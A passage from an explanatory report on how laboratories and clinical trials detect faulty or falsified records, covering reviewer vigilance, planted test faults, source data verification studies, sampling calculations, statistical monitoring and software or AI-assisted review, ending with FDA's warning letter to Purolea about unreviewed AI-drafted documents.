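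Changing the question worked better at first. When experimenters asked people which item looked most like the target, instead of whether a target was present, the effect disappeared. But people then pick an item from every display, including those with no target. An airport couldn't search a bag for every passenger, but a laboratory might well ask its reviewer to name the most questionable entry in each run of 24 injections, which would mean one closer look per run. In a follow-up experiment, though, people were asked in a second step whether the chosen item really was a target, and they went back to missing the rare ones. A laboratory that tried this might need someone other than the first reviewer to judge the chosen entry.

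Breaks reduce tiredness. In the clock test, volunteers who rested for half an hour after their first half hour recovered fully. Two people taking turns would get roughly the same benefit. Klein and Feltmate also describe a study in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Urging people to pay attention is less reliable. Shalev reports that performance rose sharply when Mackworth telephoned volunteers to encourage them, but telling them to expect more signals while an aircraft was in a danger zone had no effect. The ringing telephone may have helped more than the message. For people supervising software, *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes another kind of rotation, handing the task back to the person from time to time. A laboratory could do this by having reviewers read a few runs each week with the flags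 switched off.

Rewards may also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that reward reduced the rare-target effect, which gives some support to Newton and McDowall's idea of rewarding reviewers for the errors they catch. A firm would have to be careful about how it paid, since a bonus per query would encourage reviewers to raise needless queries.

Planted faults are the best-tested remedy. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes earlier work in which Wolfe's group tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Detection rose only when people were given short bursts in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right. The bursts also raised false alarms.

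Becker and colleagues scattered the planted targets through the ordinary work instead. In their first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays of L shapes for a T, which appeared in 10% of them. In another block, they added 50 displays that all contained a T and circled the T in red after each one. Students found more of the real targets in the blocks with extra targets, whether the extras were scattered or came in a burst, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Hits on real targets also rose in the eye-tracking experiment, from 68.0% to 75.6%, and in a fourth experiment with 81 people, from 68.7% to 74.4%.

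These are modest gains. At 75.6%, people still miss about a quarter of the targets.

In the second experiment, people looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied which one they planted. When they planted only Ts, detection of real Ts improved most and detection of real Os didn't improve. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at letters resembling the target they had met most often, which may explain the difference. A laboratory that planted only moved baselines might therefore train its reviewers to find moved baselines without making them better at finding altered weights.

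Feedback was not essential. In the fourth experiment, even people who never learned which targets were planted got better at detecting the frequently planted one. The researchers conclude that planting works mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, partly because the group that received it did better overall (75.1% against 68.0%). But they found no sign that the gap was larger in the block with feedback than in the block without it, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

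Airports already test screeners with software that projects a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. When screeners detect one, the software immediately tells them it was false. Screeners whose monthly score falls too low have to retrain. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that hadn't. They also note that the system's performance data are classified, which makes it difficult to know how well it is tuned.

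A laboratory that copied this would face two problems. The first is the number of faults it would have to plant. In Becker's first experiment, planting targets raised the share of displays containing one from 10% to 25%. To reach 25%, a laboratory with 10,000 results a year and 10 real faults would have to plant about 3,300 faulty results. Planting 100 would raise the prevalence from 0.1% to about 1.1%, which might help, but none of these experiments tested such a small increase from such a low starting rate.

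The second problem is that a fabricated entry in an official audit trail would be a false record. The laboratory would have to plant faults in copies of old runs, mix the copies into the reviewers' queue, and keep them out of any decision about a real batch. The quality unit must be able to identify the copies, but reviewers shouldn't be able to tell them from live runs. This is awkward, though probably no more so than inserting an image of a bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag to test airport screeners.

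Planting faults in the records would measure detection even if it didn't improve it. Most firms don't know their reviewers' hit rate. Inspectors' reliability was also unknown in the US nuclear weapons programme when See (2015) tested 82 inspectors for it in *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*. Researchers had studied visual inspection for about a century, but nobody had examined how reliable it was for those parts. A laboratory that planted 100 faults a year and saw its reviewers catch 70 could estimate their hit rate at 70%, give or take about nine percentage points. It could use that figure in its risk assessment instead of an optimistic 90%, and show it to an FDA inspector who asked how the firm had proven that its review was reliable. The figure would apply only to the kinds of fault that were planted, and it might be too high if reviewers knew about the planting.

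## Does reading every record find more than reading some of them?

A firm that reads every audit trail spends most of its time on sound records, but reading only a sample leaves some faulty ones unopened. Laboratories don't seem to have published a comparison of the two policies. People who run clinical trials have made several, because checking records takes up a large part of a trial's budget.

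### Comparing the trial's form with the hospital's record

In a clinical trial, hospital staff copy data from patients' medical records onto the trial's case report form, which goes to the sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial. In source data verification (SDV), a monitor working for the sponsor visits the hospital and compares the form with the medical record. If the record gives a blood pressure of 135 and the form has 153, the monitor queries the entry and the hospital corrects it.

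Source data verification is close to second-person review, since a trained person compares a reported figure with the records behind it and nearly always finds that they agree. It is easier in one respect, because the monitor has two documents that ought to match and usually doesn't have to judge a colleague's reasons. Medical records can still be hard to interpret. In *Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)* (Lane, Davis and colleagues, 2013), two experienced data managers rechecked the records of 161 patients. They needed 51 minutes per patient on average, and one of the problems was the knowledge needed to understand the notes.

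*Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* reports that visits of this kind became standard in the 1990s, at least in trials run by drug companies, after several widely reported frauds. Many sponsors aim to check every entry, although the international standard for trials doesn't require it. In *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) report that estimates of SDV's share of a trial's cost range from 25% to 40%.

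### What monitors corrected in 1,168 trials

The largest count of corrections produced by source data verification (SDV) is in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (2014), in which Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues analysed 1,168 completed studies from 53 sponsors. They attributed a correction to SDV if the hospital made it while a monitor's query was open. Because monitors often leave handwritten notes instead of filing a query, they also attributed to SDV any correction that followed soon after a monitor's check and had no other query to explain it. The second rule probably includes some corrections that SDV didn't cause.

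Source data verification (SDV) led to corrections in a median of 1.1% of entries. All data-cleaning methods combined, including automatic checks, corrected 3.7%. The median for SDV was highest in cancer trials, at 2.7%, and lowest in studies that measure how the body handles a drug, at 0.5%.

The authors concluded that general SDV has limited value for quality control. They had an interest in that answer, since most of them worked for drug companies that pay for SDV and three worked for Medidata, which supplied the data and sells trial software. A more basic difficulty is that corrections count only the faults that monitors noticed. With *p* for prevalence and *h* for the hit rate, the share of entries corrected is

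*p* × *h*

and 1.1% fits very different trials. If 1.2% of entries were wrong, the monitors caught about 90% of the errors. If 5.5% were wrong, they caught 20%. The first trial hardly needs checking, and the second needs better checkers.

Hamidi and colleagues looked for *h* in the literature and didn't find it. They read 182 articles in full and kept 28 that dealt with the quality of SDV, 16 of them with numbers. Every assessment was relative, for example counting the errors one method missed and another caught, and none established how many errors there were. The reviewers find it ironic that trials must keep calibration records for their devices, while nobody calibrates the people who check the data.

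### One cancer trial, analysed twice

In *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012) asked whether corrections made by checking source data changed the trial's result. Their trial compared two treatments in 533 patients with advanced cancer at 75 British hospitals. After recruitment closed, the trial team decided to verify the important data for every patient. Monitors did this separately from the trial and entered their version in a second database, so the researchers could run the whole analysis on both.

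The main outcome was survival. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death in the two groups, was 1.18 with both the original and the verified data. The monitors had found different dates of death for 13 patients, mostly by a few days or weeks. In two cases only the year differed, which looks like a clerical error. They also found 29 deaths that were missing from the original database. These errors were spread evenly across both treatments, so they hardly affected the comparison.

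Tumour shrinkage, a secondary outcome that doctors judge from scans, did change. The new treatment still looked better, but its odds ratio fell from 2.45 to 1.67 after the monitors found 125 scans that weren't in the original data. The researchers think a tracking system for missing scans, and a committee that didn't know which treatment each patient had received, might have protected this outcome better.

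The monitors also missed things, despite checking everyone:

- The original team had already identified four patients who should never have entered the trial. The monitors didn't flag any of them, perhaps for want of clinical knowledge.
- Of 495 scans in the original data, the monitors' version lacked 35, or 7%.
- The original data contained 29 serious adverse events (grave medical problems during the trial) that the monitors' version lacked. The monitors' version had 36 that the original lacked.

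The researchers also checked the main outcome, survival, by matching their patients against the register of deaths kept by Britain's national statistics office. The result was again 1.18. They estimated that the register check cost £2,023, compared with £21,412 for verifying survival by visits. Nobody at a trial hospital could have edited the register. The balance's own record was the best evidence in the earlier example of the altered weight for the same reason.

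This was only one trial, and date of death is among the most objective medical outcomes. The hospitals were not paid per patient, so they had no obvious motive for fraud. *Impact of source data verification on data quality in clinical trials* (Andersen, Byrjalsen and colleagues, 2015) found a smaller effect on data quality in three trials at the last stage of testing before approval. The error rate after complete verification was only 0.26 percentage points lower than after partial verification.

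### Heavy and light checking, assigned by lot

The best evidence on whether reading every record finds more than reading some comes from ADAMON, a German study. Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to heavy or light monitoring. Heavy monitoring meant verifying all the data for all patients. Under light monitoring, monitors confirmed that every patient existed and had consented, then checked other key data for a sample, usually at least 20% or 50% of a site's patients, depending on the trial's risk and on problems found earlier. In low-risk trials, light monitoring included only one visit to each site.

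Afterwards, auditors who didn't know which kind of monitoring each site had received checked the files of 1,618 patients, spending about 2.6 hours on each. They counted the major faults remaining in consent, patient selection, treatment, measurement of outcomes, and reporting of serious adverse events. Unlike in the other studies, the auditors judged both groups by the same standard, regardless of what the monitors had noticed.

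At least one major fault was found in 64.2% of the heavily monitored patients and 59.2% of the lightly monitored ones. After adjustment for differences between trials and sites, the two groups were practically equal. Heavy monitoring could still have a small benefit, of at most 8.2 percentage points, but it took 2.7 times as much time on site as light monitoring.

The extra reading achieved so little because source data verification (SDV) finds disagreements between documents, and most of the faults were in what people had done. Staff had run a blood test late, ignored a rule for adjusting the dose (227 times), or let a patient sign the consent form without a date. If nobody did the blood test, the medical record and the case report form both lack a result, so the two documents agree. By the time a monitor arrives, it is also too late to do the test.

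Brosteanu and colleagues also found no consistent fall in faults among patients who joined a site later, after its staff had received visits and queries. This is weak evidence against the idea that being checked makes people more careful, though every site expected some checking and knew about the audits.

Heavy monitoring did look better in one respect. The auditors found 290 serious adverse events that sites had reported late or not at all. At heavily monitored sites, 18% of these events had not been reported at all, compared with 31% at lightly monitored sites. A late report protects patients much better than no report, so a sponsor with an unfamiliar drug might reasonably pay for the extra visits.

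ADAMON also allows a rough estimate of a hit rate, which almost nobody else has managed. Monitors in both groups had to look at every patient's consent, and for 1,402 patients there was an audit to compare with. The monitors had reported a consent fault in 432 of these cases. In another 76, the auditors found one that the monitors had not reported. If all of these were real faults, the monitors caught

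432 ÷ (432 + 76) = 85%

The true figure is probably lower, because neither number includes faults that both the monitors and the auditors missed. A missing date on a consent form is also about the easiest fault to see. The auditors found a consent fault in 7.0% of the patients the monitors had passed under heavy monitoring and 8.7% of those passed under light monitoring, so monitors with less to read don't seem to have read more carefully.

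START, a large international trial of HIV treatment, seems at first to contradict this. *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial* (2020), by Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues, compares 99 of its sites that received a yearly visit with 97 that received none. All of these sites also had their data checked centrally and checked themselves twice a year. Monitoring found a major problem in 6.4% of participants at the visited sites and 3.8% at the others.

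START counted the problems that were found, leaving out any fault that nobody noticed at an unvisited site, whereas ADAMON counted the problems that remained after monitoring. By START's measure, heavy monitoring would have done better in ADAMON too, because its monitors reported faults in 465 patients and the light monitors reported them in 287. Monitors do find more faults when they visit more often, but in ADAMON the auditors found no fewer faults left in the files after heavy monitoring.

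The visits in START cost just over US$2 million. The visited sites had 134 participants with a problem, compared with about 79 expected at the unvisited sites' rate, so each of the 55 extra cost about $37,000 to find. Most problems in both groups concerned consent, and the visits uncovered no fraud or altered data. Wyman Engen and colleagues judged that the visits were of limited value to the trial.

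OPTIMON, a French study, compared the monitoring drug companies do with monitoring scaled to the risk for patients. Veeva's *Optimisation of monitoring for clinical research studies* describes the plan for a randomised comparison with about 1,800 patients. *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a 2021 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, pooled two large comparisons of this type, presumably ADAMON and OPTIMON. The ratio of major findings was 1.03, with a range of uncertainty from 0.81 to 1.33, so risk-scaled monitoring might be somewhat better or worse. The reviewers were moderately certain that it was no worse. They also describe a study in which verifying only targeted data left slightly more errors than full verification, a difference of 1.47 percentage points.

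This result doesn't apply directly to laboratories. ADAMON left out high-risk trials, partly because in those trials its light scheme would have been almost as heavy as the full one. Trials can also tolerate random errors that laboratories can't. If ten dates of death are wrong in each group, the comparison between the groups barely changes. But if an assay result is wrong for one batch of tablets, correct results for other batches don't make up for it.

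### The chance of noticing one of five

The trade-off between reading more and reading better can be quantified. Suppose a laboratory has *k* faulty records scattered at random among its results, and a reviewer reads a random share *f* of all the records with hit rate *h*.

1. The chance that a particular faulty record is among those read is *f*.
2. The chance that the reviewer reads it and notices the fault is *f* × *h*.
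3. The chance that the fault gets through is 1 − *fh*.
4. If the faults are independent of each other, the chance that all *k* get through is (1 − *fh*)^*k*.

So the chance of noticing at least one is about

1 − (1 − *fh*)^*k*

If there are five faults and a reviewer reads a random tenth of the records with a hit rate of 70%, *fh* is 0.07 and the chance of finding at least one fault is 1 − 0.93⁵, or 30%. If the same reviewer reads every record and the hit rate drops to 20%, for the reasons given in the previous section, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Reading everything finds more despite the lower hit rate because, on average, nine faults in ten are in records outside the sample.

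A well-chosen tenth of the records contains much more than a tenth of the faults. The calculation then uses *c*, the share of the faults that lie in the records chosen for reading, in place of *f*. For a random sample, *c* equals *f*.

| What the reviewer reads | Faults it contains (*c*) | Hit rate (*h*) | Chance of noticing at least one of five | Average number noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 10% | 70% | 30% | 0.35 |
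| Everything, inattentively | 100% | 20% | 67% | 1.0 |
| A well-chosen tenth | 80% | 70% | 98% | 2.8 |
| Everything, with full attention | 100% | 70% | 99.8% | 3.5 |
| A badly chosen tenth | 2% | 70% | 7% | 0.07 |

Only the product *c* × *h* matters, so a firm that switches from reading every record to reading a chosen part finds more faults if the new product is larger than the old hit rate. In the table, reading everything beats the well-chosen tenth only if the hit rate stays above 56% throughout, but it beats the random tenth if the hit rate is above 7%. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to catch isolated faults, and almost all the gain from reading fewer records comes from choosing them well.

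The hit rates of 70% and 20% are invented, and ADAMON does not support the idea that people become sharper when they have less to read. If *h* stays the same, reading a chosen tenth of the records always finds fewer faults than reading all of them. It does free nine tenths of the reviewers' time, and they could raise *h* by spending some of that time opening signals and checking reasons, but only if the firm lets them keep it.

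Noticing one of five faults is enough if a single moved baseline makes the quality unit go through all of that analyst's work. But if each fault could send a bad batch to patients, the firm wants to notice all five, and the chance of that is (*ch*)^*k*. This is about 6% for the well-chosen tenth of the records, and only 17% even for reading every record with full attention.

### How would a firm know it had chosen well?

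The last row of the table is the dangerous case because an analyst who knows that reviewers look at hand-drawn baselines can alter a weight instead. The records chosen for review then contain fewer faults than a random sample would.

*Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* looked at what monitors found in 43 studies that followed ADAMON's scheme for rating risk in trials. Studies rated high-risk received more visits but didn't produce more findings. The researchers suggest that risky studies are better prepared because more people are watching them. A rating can accurately reflect how much harm a fault would do but poorly predict where the faults are.

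A firm could test its choice of records by also reading a random sample of the ones it didn't choose, but this works well only if faults are common. The invented laboratory has 10,000 results a year, 10 of them with faults. If the 1,000 results chosen for review include 8 of the faults, the other 9,000 contain 2. A reviewer who reads 300 of those 9,000 each year would on average read a faulty one every 15 years and, at a hit rate of 70%, notice a fault about every 21 years. Planting faults in the records would test the choice sooner, but only for kinds of fault that somebody has already thought of.

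### Habits are easier to catch than single faults

Random samples do much better when the same fault keeps recurring. If it is present in a share *p* of all records and a reviewer reads *n* of them, the chance of noticing it at least once is

1 − (1 − *ph*)^*n*

If an analyst secretly alters 2% of results to make them look better, and a reviewer spots 70% of the altered results they read, the reviewer has a 76% chance of catching the analyst by reading 100 results and a 94% chance by reading 200. For a 95% chance, the reviewer has to read about 3 ÷ (*ph*) results, where *p* is the share of results that were altered and *h* is the chance of spotting an altered result when reading it. Here that is 214 results. The number doesn't depend on the laboratory's total as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 214 is enough for a laboratory with 10,000 results or one with 100,000.

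This helps to explain the ADAMON results. Major faults affected about 60% of the audited patients. At that rate, if monitors detect a fault in 70% of affected patients, checking five patients gives a 93% chance of finding at least one. Light monitoring also found faults at nearly the same rate as heavy monitoring. Among the patients checked in every category, monitors reported faults in 64.1% under the light scheme and 62.0% under the heavy one. A sponsor can learn from a sample whether a site has a problem with consent forms, but checking a sample doesn't correct the forms that nobody looked at.

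If one record in a thousand has a fault, reading a random sample of 100 gives a less than 10% chance of finding one, so a sample of practical size is close to useless for detecting the rarest faults.

The formula also assumes that each record gives the reviewer a fresh chance to notice. That is reasonable when reviewers miss things through inattention, but not when they don't know what to look for. A reviewer who doesn't know that "Bb" marks a baseline ended by hand is as likely to miss the two-hundredth example as the first. If three reviewers in ten don't know the code, a firm that uses one reviewer has at most a 70% chance of catching the habit, however large the sample.

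### Faults that no single record contains

Reading records one at a time almost never reveals some faults, so for those faults the fraction of records read doesn't matter. Someone who invents a patient can invent both the medical record and the case report form, and a monitor who compares the two will find that they match.

This seems to have been roughly the problem in the Second European Stroke Prevention Study, where one site had fabricated data on 438 patients. Tudur Smith and colleagues recount that monitors missed the fraud on their visits and that central checks of the data first detected it.

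Central statistical monitoring means comparing each site's data with the other sites' data, usually by computer, and looking for patterns that honest data rarely have. Here is a simple version with invented numbers. Each hospital in a trial records the blood pressure of 50 patients, and across the trial the readings have a standard deviation of 15 units. At one hospital it is 6. The standard deviation of a sample varies by chance, with a standard error of about

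*s* ÷ √(2*n*) = 15 ÷ √100 = 1.5

so this hospital is (15 − 6) ÷ 1.5 = 6 standard errors below what one would expect. People who invent numbers tend to keep them too close to the average. Each reading on its own, 138 or 141 or 144, is perfectly ordinary, and a monitor could read all fifty without a moment's doubt.

A flagged hospital may be honest and have enrolled an unusually uniform group of patients. And if the sponsor runs 25 such tests on each of 40 hospitals and flags any result that would occur by chance only 1% of the time, it should expect about 10 flags even if every hospital is honest. A stricter threshold would let more forgers through, as happens when a human reviewer requires stronger evidence before flagging a record. But the test at least applies the same threshold to the last hospital as to the first.

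In *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits*, Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues (2015) sent a senior monitor to 21 sites of a large trial. Statistical scores had flagged 12 of them. The other 9 had low scores, but the trial's country teams had named them as possible problems. The monitor found problems at 11 of the 12 flagged sites and at 2 of the 9 others, so the scores were a considerably better guide than the suspicions of people who knew the sites. Most of the problems were minor signs of sloppy practice, and a monitor who knew which sites had high scores may have looked harder there.

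Larger comparisons leave more doubt. In the TEMPER study, described by Brosteanu and colleagues, monitors visited each site that central checks had flagged, along with an unflagged site of similar size. Cochrane pooled two studies that compared triggered visits with regular ones. Triggered visits found major problems 1.83 times as often, but the range of uncertainty ran from 0.51 to 6.55, so they could find fewer major problems than regular visits. Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2021) note in *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* that researchers have proposed many ways of deciding which sites to visit, under almost as many names. More recently, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, listed central statistical monitoring among the types of monitoring with stronger evidence, since it has improved several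 indicators of data quality.

### Two volunteers with the same blood

The closest thing to a statistical check on laboratory records is used in bioequivalence studies, which show that a generic medicine behaves like the original. Volunteers take each product on a different occasion. Staff draw blood at set times, and a laboratory measures the amount of drug in each sample, often with the same kind of chromatography as in Berg's case. Each volunteer's results for one product form a curve, or profile, that rises as the body absorbs the drug and falls as the body removes it.

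If the generic drug performs badly, somebody could remeasure samples from a volunteer with favorable results and label them as another person's. The audit trail would look normal, with real injections at the times shown, automatic processing and no redrawn baselines. It would not reveal the false label, because somebody wrote that on the tube before the software recorded anything.

FDA's DABERS and Anders Fuglsang's program SaToWIB look for such copies by comparing the profiles in a study with each other, because concentrations in two people's blood shouldn't rise and fall in step. The concentrations in this example are invented.

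| Hours after the dose | Volunteer 3 | Volunteer 17 | Ratio of 17 to 3 | Volunteer 8 | Ratio of 8 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.0 | 14.5 | 1.21 | 20.0 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 48.0 | 57.0 | 1.19 | 52.0 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 61.0 | 73.8 | 1.21 | 49.0 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 35.0 | 41.7 | 1.19 | 37.0 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 9.0 | 10.8 | 1.20 | 14.0 | 1.56 |

Volunteer 8 absorbed the drug faster than volunteer 3 and had more of it left after eight hours, so the ratio of their concentrations varies between 0.80 and 1.67. Volunteer 17's concentrations are always about 1.2 times volunteer 3's, as one would expect from the same blood at a slightly different dilution, with about one per cent measurement error. None of volunteer 17's values is suspicious by itself, and a reviewer looking for numbers repeated from volunteer 3 would find none.

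A person could spot this pair if somebody put the two curves on top of each other. The trouble is the number of pairs. With 40 volunteers and two products there are 80 profiles, which make

80 × 79 ÷ 2 = 3,160 pairs

and nobody reviewing records in the order of the run would compare them all. A computer does it in a moment.

The same number of pairs also produces false alarms. If one in 10,000 pairs of honest profiles is this similar, about 27% of honest studies would contain at least one suspicious pair. If the rate is one in 1,000, an honest study would contain about three on average. The rate depends on the drug and on the number of blood samples, since five points are more likely to match by accident than fifteen. A volunteer's own two profiles should resemble each other if the generic is equivalent to the original drug, so those 40 pairs need a different standard or have to be left out.

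One similar pair is therefore a reason to investigate, and ten pairs in one study, all favouring the generic, would be very hard to explain by chance. Investigators then have to check whether any of the blood is still in the freezer, test whether the two tubes came from the same person, and ask who labelled them. A forger who knows the method can avoid a constant ratio by varying the dilution from one sample to the next, but this takes more work than copying and leaves either more preparation steps in the records or a suspicious lack of them.

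## Can software choose what people read, or read in their place?

Reading a tenth of the records works only if that tenth contains most of the faults. Software can choose which records people read. In review by exception, a firm writes rules for the kinds of entry that need attention, validated software picks out the entries that match, and people read those.

Regulators have accepted for some time that software can help choose what reviewers read. MHRA (2015) allowed manufacturers to review an audit trail as a list of relevant data or through a validated "exception reporting" process. Under the MHRA guidance that replaced it, firms should still look for the most effective and efficient way to review their data, and the draft revision of Annex 11 encourages them to use tools.

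### Setting up the filter

Review by exception takes some preparation:

1. Take away the changes that nobody needs to make. In his walk-through for LCGC North America, McDowall assumes that no laboratory user has the right to delete data and that the laboratory has tested this. Reviewers then have no deletions to look for.
2. Decide which events matter. For McDowall these are changes that bear on the analysis itself, not logins or new accounts.
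3. Write a rule for each event and validate it. The software might then colour a run green if nobody changed anything, yellow if somebody modified data and red if somebody deleted any.
4. Have a person read whatever the software flags, with the signal open, and still look at every chromatogram.
5. Read a sample of what the software passed over, to test the rules.

Say Berg's laboratory adopts three rules. Rule A flags any baseline that a person placed by hand. Rule B flags any recalculation that turns a fail into a pass, which for these tablets means

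old result < 95.0% ≤ new result

Rule C flags any typed-in value, such as a weight, that somebody changed after the first calculation. The 14:33 entry triggers A and B because 94.2% is below the limit and 95.3% is above it. The table shows this case and some variations.

| What Berg does | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees 94.2%, lowers a correct baseline, gets 95.3% | flag | flag | – |
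| Sees 94.2%, corrects for a real air bubble, gets 95.3% | flag | flag | – |
| Sees 94.2%, lowers the typed-in weight, gets 95.2% | – | flag | flag |
| Redraws the baseline before calculating any result | flag | – | – |
| Alters the automatic settings before calculating any result | – | – | – |
| Tests the sample on an unconnected instrument first | – | – | – |

Honest and dishonest corrections trigger the same software rules, so a person still has to open the recorded signal and look for a problem, such as an air bubble, that would justify the correction.

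In the fifth row, Berg guesses from the peak's height that the sample will fail and adjusts the software's settings before it calculates anything. Rule A flags nothing because the software places the baseline, and rule B flags nothing because there is no old result to compare. The laboratory could add a rule that compares the settings with the approved version or, better, stop analysts from editing the settings. No rule applied to the official trail would help with the last row.

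How close a result is to its limit matters more than how far it moved, so a firm that flags only large changes to reduce the number of flags could miss important ones. A threshold of 2%, for example, would miss Berg's change from 94.2% to 95.3%, an increase of only 1.2%.

Validation checks that the software applies a rule as written. A tester would recalculate a sample from 94.9% to 95.0%, which should trigger rule B, and another from 95.2% to 95.6%, which shouldn't. A tester who tried only values with one decimal place could miss a rounding problem. If the software stores 94.96% and prints 95.0%, an analyst who moves a result from 94.2% to 94.96% gets a pass on paper, but a rule that uses the stored figure doesn't flag the change. Even a perfectly validated rule B does nothing about the fifth row of the table, because validation doesn't check whether the firm has the right rules.

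### How much time does a filter save?

McDowall recommends the method as a way to save time but gives no figures. The saving can be roughly estimated from the invented laboratory in the earlier workload estimate, where reading entries took 8 hours 20 minutes of the 23 hours 20 minutes of review a week. If software did the reading and flagged exactly the 100 entries that needed a closer look, review would take 15 hours, a little over a third less. Those 15 hours include the 6 hours 40 minutes for opening records, because somebody still views every chromatogram.

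Real filters flag more than that. If the software flags 200 entries and the reviewer gives each one five minutes, the closer looks take 16 hours 40 minutes and the total is back to 23 hours 20 minutes. With *q* for the share of entries that need a closer look, *s* for the seconds spent reading an entry and *c* for the seconds a closer look takes, a filter saves time only if the share it flags is below

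*q* + *s* ÷ *c*

which here is 1% + 3 ÷ 300, or 2%. Writing and validating the rules, and reading the sample, cost extra.

A filter can also raise the share of faulty results among those the reviewer opens, which might matter more than the hours it saves. The laboratory has 10 faulty results among 10,000 a year. If the rules catch 9 of them and flag only 100 results a year, 9% of what the reviewer opens is faulty, close to the 10% at which Becker's volunteers found about two thirds of their targets. If the rules catch the same 9 but flag 100 results a week for 50 weeks, the reviewer opens 5,000 results and 0.18% are faulty, hardly better than the 0.1% without a filter.

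To get from 5,000 flags towards 100, the laboratory has to reduce the number of honest changes. It can take away permissions, as in the first step, and improve its methods so that analysts rarely need to redraw the software's baselines. A stricter flagging rule would also reduce the number of flags, but it would probably miss some of the nine faults.

### A rule finds only what its author foresaw

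No general rule about changes would have flagged the trial injections at Ava, because nobody changed anything. But once somebody knows which vial position the analysts used for the trials, a single search can list two years of them, so rules are very good for measuring a problem that people already know about.

A firm can get some protection against surprises by having the software hide only the kinds of entry that people have judged harmless. If an update to the chromatography software introduces a new kind of entry, reviewers then see it without anybody first having to decide that it matters, as the usual arrangement requires. This produces more flags. It also wouldn't have helped at Ava, because an injection is about the most harmless kind of entry there is.

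Reading a sample of the unflagged records seems hopeless after the earlier calculation, in which a reviewer who read 300 of them a year noticed a fault about once in 21 years. It works much better if the reader looks for *events* that the rules should have flagged, whether or not anyone did anything wrong. Suppose rule C is broken and the software ignores all changes of weight. Nearly all such changes are honest corrections of typing errors, and they might affect 0.5% of the results. The chance that a random 300 results include at least one is

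1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

and after two years it is 95%. One unflagged weight change, however innocent, is enough to tell the firm that the rule doesn't work, provided the reader recognises it. This tests the rules the firm has. It does little to reveal the rules it lacks.

### A classifier that never said "high"

These rules all use fields such as the user, the time, and the old and new values. They can't tell whether "Baseline corrected" is an adequate reason or whether there is a bubble in the signal. A machine-learning model, which learns patterns from examples instead of following written rules, might be able to. So might a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which could read the trail alongside the laboratory's procedures and list the entries that don't fit.

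Few drug makers use AI for this kind of work yet. BioSpace's *Compliance concerns hinder rollout of AI in drug manufacturing* reports a survey of more than 400 professionals by CRB, a company that designs and builds drug plants. Only 1% said they used AI in most or all of their clinical or commercial manufacturing, and another 8% were scaling it for many applications. Almost half named accuracy or quality as a major concern.

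In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, published in Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes what can go wrong. A European client had built an AI tool to classify deviations, or departures from the expected process. The tool took a description of the incident, asked the person reporting it a few questions, and proposed a risk rating. The quality team approved every rating, and each looked reasonable.

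Then somebody compared the ratings by site and found that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low. The developers had trained the model on data from a plant that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The model relied on words such as "sterile" and gave a low or medium score when they were missing, even to some incidents that should have been rated high.

The approvers noticed nothing because they saw one rating at a time. If 15% of deviations are normally high-risk, a single "medium" is unremarkable, but the chance of 40 ratings in a row without a "high" is 0.85⁴⁰, or about 0.15%. Such a run would be a good reason to look further, though it wouldn't prove the ratings wrong, since a packaging site might really have fewer serious incidents.

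This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client. It resembles the case of the invented blood pressures, where every reading was plausible and only the spread was wrong. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on.

### FDA's letter to Purolea

FDA first responded to AI in drug manufacturing by requiring a person to clear what it produces. In October 2025, FDA investigators inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, which made homeopathic drugs, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), FDA's warning letter of 2 April, reports that they found insects and filth, and that the firm had released products without testing them for microbes.

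Purolea told the investigators that it used AI agents to write its specifications, procedures and master production records. The investigators pointed out that the company had shipped drugs without process validation, which means showing beforehand that the process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. Purolea replied that it hadn't known about the requirement, because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

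FDA cited the rule that makes the quality unit responsible for approving procedures and specifications. A firm that uses AI to draft documents must check that they are accurate and comply with the GMP rules. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts the Purolea letter as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, and BioSpace calls it apparently the first to address AI in drug manufacturing explicitly. James Boiani, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, told BioSpace that he considers it a traditional action in which AI is heavily involved. The letter supports his view, because it also cites Purolea's quality unit for not making sure that anyone reviewed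 batch records before release, a failure that can happen without a computer. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes an attorney as saying that the action doesn't mean that FDA is against AI.

A review would have caught the missing validation only if someone at Purolea already knew it was required. Everything the agent wrote could have been correct, because the fault lay in something it left out. A person with authority to sign but no more knowledge than the owner would have cleared the documents.

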